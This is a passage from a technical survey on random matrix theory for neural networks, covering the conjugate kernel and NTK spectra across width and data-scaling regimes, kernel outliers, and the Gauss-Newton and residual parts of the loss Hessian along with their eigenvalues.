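The NTK thus has the same bulk as a weighted sum of the CKs of all layers, including the input matrix $K_0$, plus a multiple of the identity. The coefficients in the sum come from the backward factor of the gradients. Each layer between a weight and the output multiplies that factor by $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$, which is about $\beta$ for two different inputs and $\chi_1$ for an input paired with itself. Multiplying $K_\ell$ by $\beta^{L-\ell}$ gives the right off-diagonal entries but makes the diagonal entries too small, and adding $r_+I$ corrects the diagonal.

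Every $K_\ell$ is positive semidefinite, so the bulk of the NTK lies above $r_+$, which is positive for any nonlinear activation. All but a vanishing fraction of the error components then shrink at comparable rates. The theorem also bounds the largest eigenvalue, but not the smallest.

Each layer's CK depends on the one before, so the spectra of the separate terms do not simply add up. Fan and Wang average over the weights of one layer at a time, starting from the last, and obtain one fixed-point equation per layer. The amount of computation needed to solve these equations does not depend on $n$, $d$ or $m$, and computing each density takes a few seconds on a laptop. The limiting distribution is the same with several outputs as with one.

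This spectrum is quite different from the power-law decay of the earlier sections because the inputs are arranged differently. In a fixed dimension, neighbouring inputs become more alike as the training set grows and fills the space, whereas here each new input is nearly orthogonal to all the previous ones.

### Tests on Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-10

Fan and Wang tested the predictions on random networks with five hidden layers. They first passed 3,000 Gaussian inputs, each with 1,000 coordinates, through layers of width 6,000 with a rescaled arctangent activation. The observed CK and NTK spectra matched the theory closely. For this activation $\beta\approx0.956$ and $\chi_1\approx1.11$, so the NTK bulk lies above $r_+\approx2.6$, while the average NTK eigenvalue is about 8.

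The infinite-width formula predicts the CK spectrum badly here. The 3,000 inputs span only 1,000 dimensions, so 2,000 of the input eigenvalues are zero. At infinite width, these would all equal 0.20 in the last layer. In the simulation, they merged with the other 1,000 eigenvalues over the layers, and the range of the spectrum widened. The variance recursion is consistent with this. In it, the variance rises from 3 to 4.0 after five layers, whereas at infinite width it would fall to 1.9.

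The second test used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and layers of width 10,000. Fan and Wang first removed the ten leading principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The images remained recognisable, and both spectra again matched the theory closely. The inner products between images ranged from about $-0.2$ to $0.2$, ten times the range for Gaussian data of the same size. The theory's orthogonality condition compares these inner products with $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.12 here, so the theory worked even for inputs that hardly meet its condition.

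With the ten components left in, the inner products ranged from about $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The CK still matched its prediction, but the NTK did not. Fan and Wang conclude that the weighted-sum approximation is sensitive to large low-rank perturbations of the data. One likely reason is that the NTK's power series gives the nonlinear terms more weight than the CK's does. The mismatch limits how far the theory applies to real images, since the removed components correspond to large eigenvalues, and a network learns fastest along their eigenvectors.

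### Widths far above the number of inputs

Between the proportional limit and the infinite-width limit lies a regime in which $n$ grows but $n/m$ tends to zero. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, studied it for one hidden layer. The CK then does converge to its expectation, with an error of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ in the largest eigenvalue of the difference. After multiplication by $\sqrt{m/n}$, the eigenvalues of that difference follow the distribution

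$$\rho_{\rm sc}\boxtimes\big((1-\beta)+\beta\mu_0\big),$$

where $\rho_{\rm sc}$ is the semicircle law on the interval from $-2$ to 2 and $\boxtimes$ again combines the random part with the spectrum of the covariance.

For $\beta=0$ the result is a plain semicircle. This agrees with the Marchenko-Pastur law for small $\gamma$, because that law's edges $(1\pm\sqrt\gamma)^2$ are then close to $1\pm2\sqrt\gamma$. One of Wang and Zhu's simulations uses a cosine activation, 1,900 inputs and 200,000 neurons. Even with more than 100 neurons per input, the bulk predicted by the semicircle extends from about 0.8 to 1.2, whereas nearly all eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel are close to 1.

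The NTK's fluctuations follow the same law. Its additional term, from the first-layer weights, has an error of order only $\sqrt{\log n/m}$, so almost all the randomness comes from the CK. The same estimate gives a lower bound on the smallest NTK eigenvalue once $m$ grows faster than $\log n$. For a centred and rescaled ReLU, which these theorems allow, the bound is about 0.27, while the average eigenvalue is 2.47. Such narrow networks are enough because $d$ grows with $n$, so there are still more parameters than inputs.

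Wang and Zhu also proved that training only the output weights gives the same training and test errors as regression with the infinite-width CK when $m$ is much larger than $n$ and the target is linear with noise. The errors of the two methods differ in the proportional limit.

### As many inputs as parameters

At the other extreme, $n$ is comparable to the number of parameters. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, by Benigni and Paquette, covers networks with one hidden layer, with $m$ proportional to $d$ and $n$ proportional to $md$. An example from Benigni's 2024 talk on this work shows why the NTK has a bulk of its own only with this many inputs. In the example, $X$ and $Y$ are independent Gaussian matrices with $n$ rows and with $d$ and $m$ columns, and $XX^\top/d$ and $YY^\top/m$ are multiplied entry by entry, as the forward and backward factors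 are in the NTK. The off-diagonal entries of the product are of order $1/\sqrt{md}$, so together they shift the eigenvalues by order $\sqrt{n/(md)}$. In the proportional limit this shift vanishes, and the product has the spectrum of the identity. When $n$ is proportional to $md$, the spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with ratio $n/(md)$.

For the actual NTK, Benigni and Paquette proved that the bulk is a Marchenko-Pastur map with ratio $n/md$, applied to a distribution that depends on $\phi'$ and the output weights. They assume inputs with independent entries and a derivative $\phi'$ without jumps, which again excludes ReLU. The formula is simplest for an odd activation such as tanh with output weights $\pm1$. The bulk then follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, multiplied by the variance of $\phi'(z)$, and its lower edge is

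$$\operatorname{Var}[\phi'(z)]\,\Big(1-\sqrt{n/md}\Big)^2.$$

When $n$ is far below $md$, this is the limit that Montanari and Zhong found for the smallest eigenvalue. The lower edge is at a quarter of that value when there are four parameters per input, and it reaches zero when there are as many inputs as parameters. At that point, the lazy model stops being able to fit arbitrary labels exactly. For activations that are not odd, the distribution under the map also involves sums of pairs of squared singular values of the weight matrix.

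The CK does not contribute to this bulk because its rank is at most $m$, which is of order $\sqrt n$. It only adds a growing group of outliers that makes up a vanishing share of the spectrum. Benigni and Paquette leave this "mini-bulk" for later work.

| Growth of $n$ | CK | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ fixed, $m\to\infty$ | $n$ deterministic eigenvalues | $n$ deterministic eigenvalues |
| $n\to\infty$, $n/m\to0$ (Wang and Zhu, one hidden layer) | expected matrix plus errors of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ | expected matrix plus errors of the same law |
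| $n$ proportional to $m$ and $d$ (Fan and Wang) | one Marchenko-Pastur map per layer | weighted sum of CKs plus $r_+I$ |
| $n$ proportional to $md$ (Benigni and Paquette, one hidden layer) | rank of order $\sqrt n$, no bulk away from zero | Marchenko-Pastur map with ratio $n/md$ |

### Outliers inherited from the data

Fan and Wang's theorem gives the density of the bulk but does not locate outliers. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) locates them for the CK, assuming slightly stronger near-orthogonality and an activation with $\mathbb E[\phi''(z)]=0$, such as tanh. If the input matrix $K_0$ has no outliers, then no layer's CK has any. Otherwise, each outlier of $K_0$ either produces one in the next layer or disappears into the bulk.

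The rule has two steps. An outlier at $\lambda$ first moves to $\ell=(1-\beta)+\beta\lambda$, like any other eigenvalue. The noise of the new layer then pushes it further out, to

$$\ell\left(1+\gamma\int\frac{t}{\ell-t}\,d\nu(t)\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the shifted and rescaled bulk. It stays separate only if this expression increases with $\ell$. When the rest of the input spectrum sits at 1, the condition is $\ell>1+\sqrt\gamma$.

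For example, the bulk for a tanh layer of width $4n$ ends at 2.25. An input outlier at 2 gives $\ell=1.93$ and a CK outlier at 2.45, and the squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and the original one is 0.56. An input outlier at 1.5 gives $\ell=1.47$, just below the threshold of 1.5, so it produces no CK outlier.

Class structure produces such outliers. If the inputs are Gaussian noise plus a class-dependent signal of strength $\theta$, the input matrix has an outlier when $\theta>(n/d)^{1/4}$. Wang and colleagues give an example of how these outliers change in later layers, using 5,000 inputs, an arctangent activation, and input dimension and widths of 15,000. Their signals have strengths 2.0, 1.18 and 1.0, all above the input threshold of 0.76. According to the formulas, the outlier from the weakest signal disappears in the first hidden layer and the outlier from the middle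 one disappears in the second.

An outlier that remains also becomes less informative, because each random layer reduces its eigenvector's alignment with the classes. Wider layers slow this decline. Among tanh networks with widths from 2,048 to 10,240, the widest kept the alignment over the most layers.

### Outliers that carry no label information

If $\mathbb E[\phi''(z)]\neq0$, the CK can have outliers even when the inputs are pure noise. Let $\beta_2=\mathbb E[\phi''(z)]^2/2$, the share of the activation's variance in its quadratic Hermite component. The expected CK contains $\beta_2$ times the squared inner products of the inputs. These squares average $1/d$, so they contribute a constant block with eigenvalue $\beta_2n/d$. Random differences in input length change the mean activation and contribute a second eigenvalue of the same size.

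*Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) calculates when these two eigenvalues leave the bulk. In its simulation, with 6,000 Gaussian inputs, 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 neurons, $\beta_2n/d$ must exceed $\sqrt{n/m}=2.45$ for them to leave. The value of $\beta_2n/d$ is 1.8 when the activation is a centred cosine of $2z$ and 4.0 when it is a centred cosine of $1.5z$, and only the network with the $1.5z$ activation had the two outliers. Neither outlier can appear if $\beta_2\le\beta$, as for a centred and rescaled GELU.

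Outliers can also reflect real structure in the inputs without helping to predict the labels. Cranston and colleagues study a version of the XOR problem with four clusters, one at each end of two perpendicular axes. Inputs are labelled by axis, so each class has mean zero and no linear function of the inputs separates the two. They proved that when $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow in proportion and the distance between clusters stays fixed, every outlier eigenvector of the CK is asymptotically orthogonal to the labels. They also ran a simulation with 5,000 inputs, $d=m=15{,}000$ and a centred ReLU, placing each cluster six standard deviations of the noise from the centre. The CK had two clear outliers. Plotting their eigenvectors against each other showed the four clusters, but no straight line separated the classes.

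The labels are a quadratic feature, and a short calculation shows how weak that feature is. If $r$ is the distance of a cluster from the centre in standard deviations, two inputs on the same axis have an expected inner product of $\pm r^2/d$, and two on different axes have zero. Squaring removes the sign, so the label vector is an eigenvector of the matrix of squared signals. Its contribution to the CK is

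$$\beta_2\,\frac{n r^4}{2d^2}.$$

For the centred ReLU, $\beta_2=0.23$, and the corresponding value in the simulation is 0.003, far too small to leave the bulk. Raising $r$ from 6 to 35 increases that value to 3.9, and an eigenvector aligned with the labels then appears among the outliers.

More data has the same effect as a stronger signal. If $n$ grows like $d^2$, the contribution no longer vanishes at a fixed $r$. With 15,000 inputs in 150 dimensions and $r=2.5$, it is 3.0. After Cranston and colleagues projected out the many other outliers in that regime, one remained, aligned with the labels. With tanh, $\beta_2=0$, so none of these changes makes the classes linearly separable along the outlier eigenvectors. The condition $\mathbb E[\phi''(z)]=0$, which keeps the CK free of spurious outliers, also removes the quadratic feature this task requires.

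## The loss Hessian in the infinite-width limit

Only the Gauss-Newton part of the loss Hessian shares the NTK's eigenvalues, so how well the NTK spectrum describes the curvature of the loss depends on the residual part. As the network gets wider with the training set fixed, the largest eigenvalue of the residual part tends to zero, but the sum of its squared eigenvalues does not.

### Two parts from the chain rule

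Write the loss as $\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i(f(x_i))$, where $\ell_i$ measures the error on input $i$. The derivative with respect to one parameter $\theta_a$ is $\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i'\,\partial_af(x_i)$. Both factors depend on $\theta$, so differentiating again with respect to $\theta_b$ gives two sums:

$$H_{ab}=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i''\;\partial_af(x_i)\,\partial_bf(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i'\;\partial_a\partial_bf(x_i).$$

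The first sum is the Gauss-Newton part, $G=\frac1nJ^\top DJ$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives $\ell_i''$. The second is the residual part $S$. For squared loss, $\ell_i''=1$ and $\ell_i'$ is the error $r_i$, which gives the formula in the first section.

If every $\ell_i$ is convex, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature comes from $S$. A nonconvex loss can give $G$ negative eigenvalues. For example, suppose the output passes through a sigmoid $s(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ before entering a squared loss. For a target of 1 and $f=-4$, the second derivative of $\frac12(s(f)-1)^2$ with respect to $f$ is $-0.016$. With a single training input, $G$ then has an eigenvalue of $-0.016$ times the NTK, however wide the network is.

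The split also depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. If the sigmoid counts as part of the network rather than the loss, the same negative curvature belongs to $S$. The results below assume a linear output layer and a convex loss.

### Second derivatives spread over many neurons

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, begin with a case in which one can write down every eigenvalue. The input $x$ is a single number, the output weights $v_k=\pm1$ stay fixed, and

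$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^m v_k\,\phi(w_kx).$$

Each weight $w_k$ affects only its own neuron, so the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2f$ is diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries $v_k\phi''(w_kx)\,x^2/\sqrt m$.

The operator norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue, which here is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum has $m$ terms of order $1/m$, so it tends to a constant. For tanh and $x=1$, the Frobenius norm tends to 0.55, while the operator norm is at most $0.77/\sqrt m$, which falls from 0.077 at 100 neurons to 0.0077 at 10,000. The sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues has $m$ terms of order $1/m^2$, so it falls like $1/m$.

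The gradient also has $m$ entries of order $1/\sqrt m$, but its length stays of order 1 because it combines the contributions of all the neurons. The largest eigenvalue of a diagonal matrix, by contrast, depends on a single neuron.

In deeper networks $\nabla^2f$ is no longer diagonal, but a similar comparison holds. Liu and colleagues bound its operator norm by the largest entry of the vector of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the neurons of a layer, whereas the size of the gradient depends on that vector's Euclidean length. A vector with $m$ entries of order $1/\sqrt m$ has length of order 1. For fully connected networks with a smooth activation, a linear output and Gaussian initial weights, they proved that the operator norm of $\nabla^2f$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, this bound holds throughout a ball of any fixed radius around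 the initial parameters, and lazy training stays within such a ball.

The theorem extends to convolutional and residual networks if $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. It fails if one layer stays narrow while the others grow. It also fails if a nonlinear function $\psi$ follows the output, because

$$\nabla^2\psi(f)=\psi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+\psi'(f)\,\nabla^2f,$$

and the term with $\psi''$ has an operator norm of order 1 at any width.

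### The theorem for the whole Hessian

Jacot and colleagues (2019) described the limits of the Hessian's moments, $\operatorname{Tr}(H^k)$, which are the sums of the $k$th powers of its eigenvalues. They assume a fixed training set, the NTK parametrisation and an activation with four continuous, bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. They take the hidden widths to infinity one after another. The loss must be convex in the outputs, and its gradient must stay bounded wherever the loss is below a given level, as it does for squared loss and cross-entropy. The result holds at initialisation and throughout any fixed training time $T$.

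Under these assumptions, for every $k\ge1$,

$$\operatorname{Tr}(H^k)-\operatorname{Tr}(G^k)-\operatorname{Tr}(S^k)\to0,\qquad \operatorname{Tr}(G^k)\to\frac1{n^k}\operatorname{Tr}\big((D\Theta)^k\big).$$

The nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ therefore tend to those of $D^{1/2}\Theta D^{1/2}/n$, a weighted version of the limiting NTK. For the residual part, $\operatorname{Tr}(S)$ has a finite limit that is random at initialisation, all moments from the third onwards vanish, and

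$$\operatorname{Tr}(S^2)\to\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\ell_i'\,\ell_j'\,\Upsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\Upsilon_{ij}$ is the limit of $\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla^2f(x_i)\,\nabla^2f(x_j)\big)$, the sum of products of matching second derivatives at two inputs. In the notation of the first section, its recursion over the layers is

$$\Upsilon^{\ell+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]\,\big(\Upsilon^\ell+2\Theta^\ell\big)+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi''(u)\phi''(v)]\,(\Theta^\ell)^2,\qquad\Upsilon^1=0.$$

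The term $2\Theta^\ell$ comes from parameter pairs with one weight in the newest layer and the other parameter below it. The term with $\phi''$ comes from pairs with both parameters below that layer. Like the NTK, $\Upsilon$ stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit.

For a single input $x=1$ and a network with one hidden tanh layer, no biases, $\sigma_w=1$ and both layers trained, the recursion gives $\Upsilon=1.23$, and the NTK is 0.86. With squared loss and an error of size 1, the Frobenius norm of $S$ is 1.11, which is larger than that of $G$. But the norm of $S$ is spread over $2m$ eigenvalues, while $G$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

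The moments add because the two parts, $G$ and $S$, become orthogonal, meaning that the Frobenius norm of $GS$ tends to zero. If $GS$ were exactly zero, every eigenvector of $G$ with a nonzero eigenvalue would lie in the null space of $S$, and vice versa. The nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ would then be the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ together with those of $S$.

Jacot and colleagues prove the orthogonality by induction over the layers, but it also follows from the bound of Liu and colleagues. The Frobenius norm of $GS$ is at most the Frobenius norm of $G$ times the operator norm of $S$. The first factor stays finite. The second falls like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, because $S$ is an average of the matrices $\nabla^2f(x_i)$ with bounded weights $\ell_i'$. This argument lets all the widths grow together, which is closer to how people widen real networks.

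### How closely the large eigenvalues match

By Weyl's inequality and the bound on the operator norm of $S$, the large Hessian eigenvalues are within about $1/\sqrt m$ of those of the Gauss-Newton part. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) argues that the average gap is smaller, of order $1/m$.

Perturbation theory explains the difference. Let $u$ be a unit eigenvector of $G$ with a positive, well-separated eigenvalue $\lambda$. Adding $S$ shifts $\lambda$ by $u^\top Su$ to first order, with a second-order correction of order $\|Su\|^2/\lambda$. The eigenvector $u$ is a combination of the training gradients, whose norm is spread over all the neurons. With one hidden layer, $S$ acts on each neuron's part of $u$ separately and shrinks it by a factor of order $\sqrt m$, so $\|Su\|^2$ is of order $1/m$. The first-order term $u^\top Su$ is a sum of $m$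 contributions of order $m^{-3/2}$ with random signs, which partly cancel, so the total is also of order $1/m$.

Dyer and Gur-Ari use a counting rule that they derived from Feynman diagrams, a tool that physicists use to organise Gaussian integrals. The rule applies to the average, over random initial weights, of a product of $q$ factors, each of which is the network's output or one of its derivatives. Link two factors if they share a parameter index that the formula sums over. If the linked groups include $E$ groups with an even number of factors and $O$ groups with an odd number, the average is at most of order

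$$m^{\,E+O/2-q/2}.$$

For squared loss, the part of $\operatorname{Tr}(S^2)$ that comes from the network's output contains two linked second derivatives and two separate outputs, so the exponent is $1+1-2=0$. In $\operatorname{Tr}(GS)$, two first derivatives and a second derivative form one group and the output is separate, so the exponent is $1-2=-1$. The rule has been proved for linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal. For other networks it is a conjecture with numerical support.

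They measured the gap between the top eigenvalues of the Hessian and the NTK in ReLU networks with two hidden layers, using two classes of MNIST, ten images per class and 100 random networks at each width $m$. The average gap fell like $1/m$, as predicted. In another test with 100 images per class, the first, third and fourth moments of the two matrices were close at initialisation, but the second moments differed substantially. After training, all four were close. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues doesn't cover ReLU, so these experiments suggest that the result can hold without the smoothness its proof requires.

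Dyer and Gur-Ari conclude that the remaining eigenvalues are of order $1/m$, which is correct only as a root-mean-square average over all directions. They divide the finite sum of squares $\operatorname{Tr}(S^2)$ by the number of parameters, which is of order $m^2$ in networks with at least two hidden layers. But Jacot and colleagues proved that with $c$ outputs $S$ has rank at most $2Lmnc$, so most of the eigenvalues in this average are zero. Because the sum of squares is spread over at most $2Lmnc$ nonzero eigenvalues, some of them must be at least of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the bound of Liu and colleagues is therefore sharp up to logarithms.

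### Squared loss: a fixed part and a fading part

With squared loss, $D$ is the identity, so in the infinite-width limit the spectrum of $G$ is that of $\Theta/n$ from the first step to the last. The residual part fades with the errors. Since $r(t)=e^{-\Theta t/n}r(0)$,

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(S(t)^2\big)\to\frac1{n^2}\,r(t)^\top\,\Upsilon\,r(t),$$

which falls exponentially. Once the network fits the data exactly, $H=G$. The minimum is not an isolated point, because the parameters that fit the data form a surface of dimension at least $p-nc$. The null space of $G$ is tangent to that surface.

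The trace takes more work because it changes for two reasons. Let $\tau_i=\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2f(x_i)$, so that $\operatorname{Tr}(S)=\frac1n\,\tau\cdot r$. The errors shrink, and the vector $\tau$ also moves, at the rate $\dot\tau=-\frac1n\Lambda r$, where $\Lambda_{ij}=\nabla\tau_i\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$ tends to a constant matrix. Integrating gives

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(S(t)\big)\to\frac1n\,r(t)^\top\Big[\tau(0)-\Lambda\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t/n}\big)\,r(0)\Big].$$

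Jacot and colleagues' published corollary for this trace has $I+e^{-t\Theta}$ where the formula above has $I-e^{-\Theta t/n}$, and it has the opposite sign on the $\tau(0)$ term. The formula above follows from their own differential equations, and its bracket reduces to $\tau(0)$ at $t=0$, as required.

At initialisation the expected trace is $\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E[\tau_if(x_i)]$. The paper omits the factor $1/n$ here too. The targets drop out because $\tau$ has mean zero. For one hidden layer, the expected trace has the same sign as $\mathbb E[\phi(z)\phi''(z)]$. This is positive for a smooth version of ReLU, whose values and second derivatives are both positive, and negative for tanh, whose second derivative has the opposite sign to its value. In the tanh example above, the expected trace is $-0.28$.

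Jacot and colleagues tested their predictions on 256 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with squared loss. Their networks had two hidden layers of width 5,000 and used either a smooth ReLU or a centred and rescaled version of it. For each activation, the first four moments of the Hessian, averaged over 250 trials, closely matched the predicted values during training. The residual part visibly affected only the first two moments, and only early in training.

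They examined orthogonality separately in a network of width 1,000. They measured the curvature that $G$ and $S$ each produce along the 20 leading eigenvectors of both matrices. The curvature from $S$ was small along directions where the curvature from $G$ was large, and vice versa. This tests the mechanism directly, though on a small data set and in a network far wider than the number of inputs.

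Researchers often drop the residual part. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026), for example, replaces the Hessian with $J^\top J/n$, on the grounds that the approximation becomes more precise as training lowers the loss. The formulas above support this claim for squared loss in the lazy regime.

### Cross-entropy: weights that change during training

For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, the cross-entropy loss on one input is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-yf})$. Differentiating twice gives

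$$\ell'=-\frac{y}{1+e^{yf}},\qquad \ell''=\frac{e^{yf}}{(1+e^{yf})^2}=\frac1{2+e^{f}+e^{-f}}.$$

The weight $\ell''(f) = 1/(2+e^{f}+e^{-f})$ does not depend on the label. Its maximum is $1/4$, at $f=0$, where the network assigns both classes equal probability, and it falls to 0.105 at $f=\pm2$ and 0.018 at $f=\pm4$. Jacot and colleagues print the formula with a 1 in place of the 2, which would make the maximum $1/3$.

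If all outputs are zero, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are a quarter of their values for squared loss. In the earlier example of 100 orthogonal inputs, the largest falls from 0.335 to 0.084. During training, the weights shrink at different speeds, so both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors change, even though the NTK is constant.

An example with two orthogonal inputs shows this. The one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of $1/\pi$, so the eigenvalues of $G$ are 0.290 and 0.210 when both outputs are zero. If one output then reaches 4 while the other stays at zero, the eigenvalues become 0.250 and 0.017, and the condition number rises from 1.4 to about 15. The top eigenvector of $D^{1/2}\Theta D^{1/2}$, which initially weighted both inputs equally, now lies almost entirely on the input that the network has not yet learned.

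The residual part also behaves differently from its counterpart under squared loss. For a correctly classified input, $\ell''=|\ell'|\,(1-|\ell'|)$, so once the network is confident, $\ell''$ and $|\ell'|$ are nearly equal and shrink together. As the loss tends to zero, $G$ and $S$ therefore vanish at the same rate, and the residual part does not become small relative to the Gauss-Newton part. Dropping it is still justified for the large eigenvalues, because the width of the network gives its operator norm an extra factor $1/\sqrt m$, but more training does not improve the relative accuracy. The theorem also covers only a fixed training time, while cross-entropy on separable data keeps pushing the outputs towards infinity.

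### How many eigenvalues are negative

A wide network that still makes errors has many negative Hessian eigenvalues. In the tanh network with one training input and both layers trained, the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to one neuron's two weights $v_k$ and $w_k$ form the block

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\begin{pmatrix}0&\phi'(w_k)\\ \phi'(w_k)&v_k\,\phi''(w_k)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is negative, so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Multiplying by the error to obtain $S$ may flip their signs, but one is still positive and the other negative. The residual part therefore has exactly $m$ negative eigenvalues. Adding $G$, which has rank one here, can reduce that number by at most one.

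The moments imply something similar for any depth. The sum of squared eigenvalues of $S$ is at most its operator norm times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. The sum of squares stays of order 1 and the operator norm falls like $1/\sqrt m$, so the absolute eigenvalues must add up to at least order $\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithms. The trace remains finite, so the positive and negative eigenvalues must nearly cancel in the sum. Since each is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ in size, at least about $m$ of them are negative. Adding the Gauss-Newton part reduces the number of negative eigenvalues by at most $nc$.

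With a single training input, halving the error halves every eigenvalue of $S$ but changes no signs. The residual part therefore keeps the same number of negative eigenvalues as the error shrinks, until the error is exactly zero. With several inputs, the signs can change if the errors shrink at different rates, but the lower bound of order $m$ remains.

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, reached a different result by assuming that $G$ and $S$ are freely independent. Roughly, this means the eigenvectors of one matrix point in random directions relative to those of the other. The spectrum of $G + S$ then depends only on the spectra of $G$ and $S$. They studied critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, with the number of parameters proportional to the number of inputs.

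In the simplest version of their model, $G$ follows a Marchenko-Pastur law with mean 1 and ratio $p/n$, and $S$ follows a semicircle law with variance $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss. The Stieltjes transform $g$ of the Hessian spectrum then solves

$$z=\frac{1}{1+(p/n)\,g}-2\varepsilon g-\frac1g.$$

With fewer parameters than inputs, the eigenvalues of $G$ lie above a positive lower edge. A small residual part broadens the bulk without pushing it below zero, so negative eigenvalues appear only above a critical loss, which is 0.044 for $p/n=1/4$. Near the bulk's edge, the density grows like the square root of the distance from the edge. As the loss rises past the critical value, the edge moves below zero in proportion to the excess, so the number of negative eigenvalues grows like the excess to the power $3/2$. Pennington and Bahri found support for this power law in simulations.

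The critical loss falls to zero at $p=n$. When $p>n$, $G$ has a null space in which nothing offsets $S$, and both models predict negative eigenvalues for any nonzero error, though in different numbers. In the free model, the fraction of negative eigenvalues approaches one half as $p/n$ grows. In a network with at least two hidden layers and a fixed training set, the rank bound allows only order $m$ of the order $m^2$ eigenvalues to be nonzero, so nearly all directions have zero curvature.

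Orthogonality and free independence conflict little if $G$ has a fixed rank and the eigenvectors of $S$ point in random directions among millions of parameters, because the product $GS$ is then small even without assuming orthogonality. The two assumptions differ substantially when the number of inputs is comparable to the number of parameters. Jacot and colleagues' theorem does not apply in that case, and free independence remains an assumption.

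The symmetry of the spectrum of $S$ about zero depends on the activation, and free independence does not determine it either. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, Pennington and Bahri set the second derivative of ReLU to zero. The lower right entry of each block then vanishes, so the two eigenvalues are equal and opposite and the trace is zero. Smooth activations break this symmetry. For tanh, the trace is $-0.28$.

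Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, so it steps uphill along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, avoid this by adding a multiple of the identity to the Hessian. They study networks with one hidden layer, a smooth, bounded activation, squared loss and an output scaled by $m^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between $1/2$ and 1. The residual part of the Hessian is block-diagonal, with one block per neuron, and shrinks like $m^{-\beta}$, while the added multiple, $\gamma m^{1-2\beta}$, shrinks more slowly. For any fixed number of steps, the regularised Hessian therefore stays positive definite with high probability if the network is wide enough.

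In the limit, each step with step size 1 removes a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\gamma)$ of the error along an NTK eigenvector, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue divided by $n$. With $\gamma=0.001$, the fraction is 0.997 for $\mu=0.351$ and 0.51 for $\mu=0.00106$, although these values of $\mu$ differ by a factor of 330. In a test with 1,000 tanh neurons and 128 data points from a target with several frequencies, the method converged considerably faster than gradient descent and Adam in both steps and computing time. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the rates more equal but requires a wider network, since the residual part must stay below the added term.

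## Bulk and outliers in the Hessians of trained networks

In trained networks of ordinary width, nearly all Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, and a few outliers are large and positive. In classification, the number of outliers is often close to the number of classes $c$. Researchers have measured this pattern since 2016 but still disagree about its cause.

### Exact spectra of small networks

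In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) studied networks small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on points from two Gaussian blobs in the plane. The networks had 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters, and two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest at every size. The additional eigenvalues in larger networks were all near zero. Training with squared loss instead of cross-entropy gave the same pattern.

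Widening the blobs until they overlapped made the top two eigenvalues grow. Cross-entropy probably accounts for part of this growth, since its second derivative stays large where the overlap keeps the predicted class probabilities away from 0 and 1.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) then varied the number of blobs. Their inputs had 100 coordinates, each blob was its own class, and the networks had two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The counts below are for networks trained with full-batch gradient descent.

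| Classes | ReLU, outliers above a chosen threshold | ReLU, outliers above the largest gap | tanh, outliers above the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 49 | 50 | not reported |

For ReLU, the number of outliers is within one of the number of classes, except where the largest gap falls among the outliers, but for tanh it does not follow the number of classes. The rule of thumb that there are as many outliers as classes therefore depends on the activation and on how the outliers are counted.

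In another experiment, on 1,000 MNIST digits, increasing the hidden layer from 10 to 70 neurons left the number and size of the large eigenvalues roughly unchanged. Training a convolutional network with batches of 512 instead of 10 led to larger outliers.

### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

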